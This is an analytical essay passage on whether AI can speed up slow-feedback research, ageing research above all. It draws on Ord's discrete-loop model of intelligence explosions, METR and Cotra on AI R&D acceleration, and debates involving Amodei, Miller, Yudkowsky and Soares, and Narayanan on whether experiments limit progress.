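Nobody has shown that AI can reliably manage loosely defined projects that take months, so the argument may still prove partly right. In its favour, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, from September 2026, describes a system that can do research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A delay of decades looks very unlikely for software. The argument is much stronger for research on ageing, because a model can't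 generate its own records of twenty-year drug trials without waiting twenty years for each one.

### Ord's model of discrete loops

Many recent models of AI progress treat improvement as continuous. If A is the capability of AI, they set

rate of growth of A = k × A<sup>r</sup>,

where k and r are constants. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A<sup>2</sup> per year, then A = 1/(1 − t) after t years. It reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after exactly one year.

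In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord objects that real improvements arrive in steps. An AI system helps to build a better one, and only then can the better one help to build the next. He calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If A<sub>n</sub> is the capability after n loops and T<sub>n</sub> is the time that loop n takes, then

A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>), and loop n ends at time T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>.

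The function f gives the size of the improvement and can grow as fast as anyone likes, provided that its values are finite.

Suppose that the generation time can never fall below some minimum, T<sub>min</sub>. The proof that A then stays finite is short:

1. By any time t, the process has completed at most t/T<sub>min</sub> loops, which is a finite number.
2. A starts at a finite value, and each loop adds a finite amount.
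3. A finite number of finite amounts has a finite sum, so A is finite at time t.

Growth can still eventually overtake any exponential. If each loop in the earlier example takes a year and adds A<sup>2</sup> to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years. Each loop roughly squares A, whereas an exponential multiplies it by the same factor each time. But after one year, when the continuous version reaches infinity, A has only reached 2.

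Ord's full theorem covers generation times that keep shrinking. A singularity occurs if, and only if, the generation times have a finite sum and A grows without limit as the loops continue. When both conditions hold, infinitely many loops finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before then. No singularity occurs if A never passes some ceiling, even after infinitely many loops, or if only finitely many loops fit before any given date, however large the improvements.

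In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. This makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at which point speed is infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory has to make the chips. The first five doublings still take just under four years. After that, speed grows exponentially, doubling every month and increasing about 4,000-fold a year, but it never becomes infinite.

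Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely in practice. Growth would then speed up while AI shortened the loops, become exponential at a faster rate once the loops could get no shorter, and level off as the improvements ran out.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out only something that, as Ord acknowledges, probably no researcher in the field literally expects. Progress could still be fast and dangerous, and he points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. The theorem does show that the rate of improvement alone is not enough for a forecast, because two processes with the same growth so far can have very different futures if only one can keep shortening its loops. Ord therefore proposes that AI companies report their generation times.

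### A loop of three years

We can apply the model to a process in which every improvement has to wait for a three-year mouse study. Ten years is enough time for three loops, or two if each study needs an additional year of turnaround, and overlapping the studies doesn't increase that number. The table shows the total improvement over ten years for loops of different lengths.

| Improvement per loop | Three-year loop (3 loops) | One-year loop (10 loops) | One-month loop (120 loops) |
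|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | about 93,000 times |
| Doubling | 8 times | 1,024 times | about 10<sup>36</sup> times |
| Tenfold | 1,000 times | 10<sup>10</sup> times | 10<sup>120</sup> times |

The largest of these numbers are unrealistic, because any real process would reach a limit long before it got to them. But the comparison between short and long loops still holds over a smaller range. A one-month loop that adds 10% each time achieves more in a decade than a three-year loop that brings a tenfold improvement each time. To match it, each three-year loop would have to bring about a 45-fold improvement.

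The model limits the number of improvements but not their size. A brilliant choice of drug in the first loop could be worth more than a hundred cautious steps. How much more a very capable AI could get from each experiment is a separate question, on which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered estimates. Ageing research also differs from Ord's example, in which a better AI system helps to build the next one, because only the knowledge from an experiment helps to design the next drug, not the longer-lived mouse itself.

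### Which AI research loops wait for physical outcomes

In Ord's examples, the loops that improve AI range in length from seconds to decades. The shortest is for a scaffold, the software around a model that manages its tools and instructions, and the longest is for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips.

| Loop | Approximate time | What it mostly waits for |
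|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an agent's scaffold | Seconds | Computation |
| One reinforcement learning update (Liu and colleagues' timed run) | 8 minutes | Program tests and computation |
| Designing and pretraining a better model | Months | Computation |
| Designing and making a better chip | Probably a year or more | Design work and factories |
| Replacing today's lithography | Decades | Physical engineering |

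The shortest feedback loops can't sustain progress on their own. As Ord notes, an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. A company can improve its algorithms and train new models on the chips it already has, though chip factories and power stations take years to build, and those delays could slow AI down considerably.

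Evidence suggests that these faster loops are already speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal company data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

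Even in AI research, experiments hold back some of the gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing).

If computing power stays the same, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Progress speeds up less than labour grows because ideas have to be tested. But these tests run on computers, so a company can buy more capacity and try ideas on small models first.

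A few questions in AI research can take years to answer, such as whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America mentions this as a case where reinforcement learning is hard to apply. Companies can partly work around the delay by funding several directions and judging each by its early results, but these surrogate outcomes can mislead.

Most AI research doesn't have the long wait that dominates ageing research, so we can infer almost nothing about its pace from ageing research's limit of three loops per decade. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times, increasing about a thousandfold, before a mouse study started today produced results.

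## The dispute over whether more intelligence removes the wait

By the time a mouse study that starts today is finished, AI systems will probably be far more capable than they are now. Whether such systems would still have to wait for studies of that kind is a matter of dispute. The argument that they would has four premises:

1. To become good at work in a slow domain, a system needs real outcomes from that domain.
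2. Nothing faster can replace those outcomes.
3. The system has to collect some of the outcomes in series, because one result determines what to try next.
4. Skill learned in other domains does not carry over well enough to make up for missing outcomes.

If all four premises are true, even a superintelligent system could not become good at slowing human ageing much faster than the outcomes arrive. If only the premise that experiments must run in series is false, the system would still have to wait, because a batch of experiments run at once takes as long as a single experiment. To avoid waiting, it would need a faster substitute for real outcomes, or enough skill gained elsewhere to do without them.

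### Practice and missing records

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts all four premises and applies them to most kinds of work, not only medicine. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most tasks. The internet contains vast amounts of actual software, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help where there are no examples to learn from. Simulation would not help either, because some data, such as what customers will pay for, don't exist until someone offers a product.

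The premise that outcomes arrive in series is weak for this kind of work, because a company that puts an AI system into thousands of shops gets thousands of outcomes in parallel, most of them within weeks. One reader also replied to Reed that a model's ability to generalise can improve abruptly after long training, an effect called grokking. The reader said that a few industries where AI is easy to deploy might supply enough data to trigger it, but conceded that nobody knows how much data that would take.

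The psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes a similar argument about longevity in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. Language models learned from billions of examples, and people could rate their answers within seconds. Miller argues that biology has neither advantage. He guesses that researchers have about 0.01% of the data they would need to cure ageing, and expects feedback on any treatment to take years or decades. Researchers have already trained insulin policies on patients' blood sugar, so he goes too far when he writes that nobody knows how to do reinforcement learning from physiological feedback. But blood sugar responds within hours, so this example doesn't refute his point about long-term effects.

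### Six ways round a slow experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think real outcomes are much easier to replace. They accept that some waiting would remain. If a shopper spends two hours of a three-hour trip on horseback, replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the trip only to 72 minutes. But in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they list six ways better thinking can reduce the need for slow experiments. Their argument is about science in general, and the six ways differ a good deal in how much they would help with ageing.

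A more intelligent system could learn more from existing data. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919, so careful physicists already had good reason to believe it. Research on ageing could benefit too. About 15% of the agents in the mouse programme work at the first dose tried, so a system that read the same literature and always chose correctly would get six to seven times as many successes from each round. But each round would take just as long, and biologists have no theory of ageing that makes predictions as exact as Einstein's.

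The best solution would be an early blood test for slower ageing that is as reliable as waiting for the outcome, but someone has to establish that it is reliable. Doing this for bone density took twelve years and the records of about 50 completed trials. A very capable AI could probably do the analysis in days and might speed up the negotiations over data, but there are no trials yet of drugs that slow human ageing for it to analyse.

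A reader at Asimov Press suggests that an AI as capable as the best researchers might invent such tests, perhaps using accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If the tests predicted the effect in people with 99% certainty, human trials could be short. The reasoning is sound, but 99% is a demanding standard. Researchers would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, each checked against what happened in people, to be 95% confident from a test's record alone that it is right at least 99% of the time. They could collect that many for drugs that act within weeks, but for ageing they would need strong evidence about the mechanism instead.

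Running many quick, less reliable tests in parallel can give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If eleven such tests are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But tests of ageing are unlikely to be independent. If a drug causes damage that appears only after five years, eleven month-long tests will all miss it.

Putting several questions into one experiment would work well in mice. With five drugs there are 32 possible combinations, including no drug at all. If ten mice receive each combination, 160 of the 320 mice get any given drug and 160 do not. That is enough to detect a 10% gain in lifespan from each drug, provided that the drugs don't interfere with each other much. Five separate two-group studies would need 1,600 mice. The experimenters would also get initial data on combinations without waiting for the single-drug results, which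 might save a whole round of experiments. More intelligence would help because the data would be hard to interpret.

Faster equipment and better methods can reduce turnaround. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, so that one order to a laboratory replaces many. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because methods improved. But the mice would still take three years to age.

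One way to avoid waiting for a test is to prepare for every likely answer. Engineers programmed GPS satellites to work whether or not Einstein's correction for the speed of clocks was right. A doctor could give a patient ten promising drugs at once, without knowing which of them work. But unlike an unused clock correction, a drug that doesn't work can still do harm. If each drug had an independent 5% chance of causing some serious hidden damage, the chance that at least one of the ten did would be about 40%.

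Readers who disagreed with Miller proposed more substitutes, including trillions of experiments on tissue in tiny laboratory chips, tests on short-lived animals such as worms, and a simulation of the body from first principles. Experiments on chips and worms produce results quickly, but researchers don't yet know how well those results apply to people. Miller objected to the simulation, arguing that biology has no first principles comparable to the physical laws behind weather models. The reader who had proposed it replied that a superintelligence could start from individual atoms and then simplify, as weather models do. Simulating every atom would take billions of years at present computing speeds, so the proposal depends on finding a simplification that still predicts ageing correctly.

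Another reader expected China to let an AI collect medical data more freely than the United States would. Freer collection could provide far more records of existing treatments, and perhaps speed up recruitment for trials, but it could not provide twenty-year results for a new drug. The reader accepted that slow experiments might be necessary but still expected the major medical advances within a decade. That is probably long enough for only one complete human trial that measures deaths.

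### Why a century might fit into ten years but not one

Dario Amodei takes a middle position. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratories. He predicts that they would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He accepts that experiments take a certain time and that scientists have to repeat and revise them, one after another, some minimum number of times. But he thinks this minimum is small, most projects can run in parallel, and better tools would gradually replace some of the slow experiments.

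Amodei's tenfold speed-up rests on his estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. More and better researchers might have found this use earlier.

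This argument is reasonable, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because people remember the neglected idea that became CRISPR and don't count the neglected ideas that would have led nowhere. Most of his examples are also tools that researchers can try out quickly. A biologist can find out within days or weeks whether a gene edit worked, so the history of such tools is much better evidence about research with quick results than about research on ageing.

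Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one, because the first results take time to arrive. Suppose that every discovery takes four year-long experiments in series, and that laboratories can pursue 1,000 discoveries at once. After one year they would have finished none, and after four years all 1,000. With more laboratories, they could finish more discoveries in four years, but still none in one. To make a century of progress in one year, researchers would have to get almost everything right at the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new equipment. Similarly, under Ord's theorem, a minimum loop time rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth.

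On ageing, Amodei is closer to Miller than the headline figure suggests. He lists a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the things this decade of rapid progress might bring, but adds in a footnote that people may not know by then whether it has happened. A 60-year-old who took a successful treatment would not turn 150 for another 90 years, and a learning system could not use that outcome as a reward until then. Amodei therefore thinks the most important need may be measurements of ageing that stay reliable when researchers optimise for them. He does not explain how anyone would establish their reliability within the decade.

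He also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% to support the forecast. In the mouse programme, rapamycin started late in life produced a smaller gain of 9% to 14%. Higher doses and earlier treatment may do better, but doubling lifespan would require something very different from the drugs tested so far.

### Could a trial take one year?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since only a huge study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He thinks other very effective drugs could go from start to finish in about a year.

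Teslo objects to the one-year figure, which she attributes to a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to the transcript, Patel suggested a year for the sake of argument, and Amodei said only that trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast". But Teslo's objection applies equally to the estimate in Amodei's essay.

She separates the chance that a drug succeeds from the time it takes to test. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed. If each test took six years and a company tested one drug at a time, finding a drug that works would take ten tests on average, or 60 years. If AI designed drugs that always worked, it would take one test, or six years. This exaggerates the saving, because many drugs fail in shorter early trials and companies test several in parallel. Still, a higher success rate can save a great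 deal of time by avoiding failed tests, though it cannot shorten the successful one.

Teslo also doubts that AI could reach such a high success rate without more human data. Researchers use small early trials to learn how a drug behaves in the body, and large late ones mainly to confirm whether it works. Cells and animals are imperfect models of human biology, so an AI system that designs drugs would need results from many more of these early trials. Early trials are fairly quick, so they are the most promising place to speed up learning.

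Amodei's point about large effects still matters, but how much it matters for ageing depends on whether a drug slows the process or reverses it. In adults, the risk of death roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose a drug stopped ageing completely from the first dose and was tested in people whose risk of death is 2% a year. At first, the treated and untreated groups would have the same risk, and even after a year the untreated group's risk would be only about 9% higher. The table shows roughly how long a trial would take to detect the difference, calculated with the formula for trial size. It also shows the wait for a drug that immediately made people biologically ten years younger, which would cut their risk of death by 58%.

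| Participants | Drug that stops ageing | Drug that reverses ten years of ageing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 to 5 years | about 5 months |
| 100,000 | just over 2 years | about 2 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 year | 1 to 2 days |

One-year trials are therefore possible in principle for a drug that reverses ageing, but not for one that only slows it, even at enormous cost, because slowing ageing cannot have a larger effect than stopping it. Even a drug that reversed ageing would probably take time to work, and a short trial could not reveal harm that takes years to appear.

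### Transfer from simulated tasks to real ones

An AI system would need fewer real outcomes if skills learned elsewhere carried over to slow domains. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many tasks by doing them inside real organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Collecting the experience takes time, and people are reluctant to let a system make expensive mistakes on their behalf. Cotra thought that practice on games, software and simulations might greatly reduce the need for real experience. Her example was a system that learns to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million because it has already made millions of attempts at video games.

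Even that thousandfold saving would not be enough for ageing if the same numbers applied. At the mouse programme's current rate, 10,000 results would take more than 3,000 years. Many more laboratories in parallel could shorten that greatly, but not to less than one mouse lifetime.

Narayanan named several observations that would count against his view, including a real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Simulator-trained policies were already controlling walking robots and the plasma in a tokamak before the debate, and newer ones have since done so on more machines. But engineers know the physics of those systems well, so these successes are little evidence about advising clients or planning weddings, where nobody can write down people's behaviour as equations.

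He also said that a personal assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights by 2026 would be a big shift. The evidence on reliability is mixed. Leading models can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week, but OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR also found models far weaker at using a computer by sight than at programming. These results don't test a personal assistant directly.

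Narayanan told Cotra that his views would change substantially if AI companies gave their own systems broad responsibility, including control over purchases and teams. OpenAI's research system is a large step towards that scenario, but people at the company still set the priorities and judge the results.

If companies instead had to gather billions of examples for each job, that would count against Cotra's worry, and she said she would welcome it because it would give people more warning of danger. Companies still build training tasks for particular skills. Reed describes a supplier whose engineers each spend about a week on a training environment that fixes one observed weakness. Patel asked Amodei why companies do this if their models generalise so well. Amodei compared the practice to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when training on a much wider range of text produced skills that nobody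 had specifically taught. He said models already transfer skills from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

Reed finds this unconvincing because the companies have published so little evidence for it. The growth in time horizons somewhat supports Amodei, since models now handle tasks much longer than the ones in published accounts of their training. However, most of this transfer is from short software tasks to longer ones.

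General-purpose models have planned protein-synthesis experiments and designed proteins that bind their targets, so some skill learned elsewhere carries over to biology. Those results arrive within days or weeks. A model might be equally good at choosing drugs that prevent disease twenty years later, but nobody can test that yet.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain suggests that this has begun (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments, in the past two years. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses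 had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk.

The survey has two important weaknesses. Its scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It also did not measure whether the hypotheses waiting to be tested were any good. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that many of them are probably worth considering, but that is only an impression.

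A backlog can also grow without any experiment taking longer. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and AI raises the number of new ideas from 100 to 200 a year. The laboratory still gets 50 results a year, but its backlog grows by 150 a year instead of 50. A second laboratory would double the results without making any experiment faster. The survey is therefore good evidence that testing capacity is scarce, but it provides little evidence about the delays that more capacity cannot remove. Robots may relieve some of the shortage, though the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that so far they can automate mostly chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

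Better choices of what to test would also help. If 20 of the 200 ideas are good, testing 50 at random will find about five of them, while a perfect selector would find all 20 in the same number of tests. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing experiments by their plausibility, their cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. But about half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so easier research does not automatically lead to better selection.

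AI companies' own studies also treat testing as a constraint. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders. In the OpenAI survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of responding scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their optimism is unsurprising, since they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji also warn that faster work on some tasks may achieve little if other essential tasks remain slow.

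Economists analysed about 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that scientists hardly used Claude for physical tasks. In the economists' scenarios, which they don't present as forecasts, AI at its current level roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output would rise by as much as 15 or 16 times. In a mouse lifespan study, removing everything except the three-year wait would make each round only 1.3 times as fast. If better choices also halved the number of rounds needed to find a good drug, the search would be about 2.7 times as fast.
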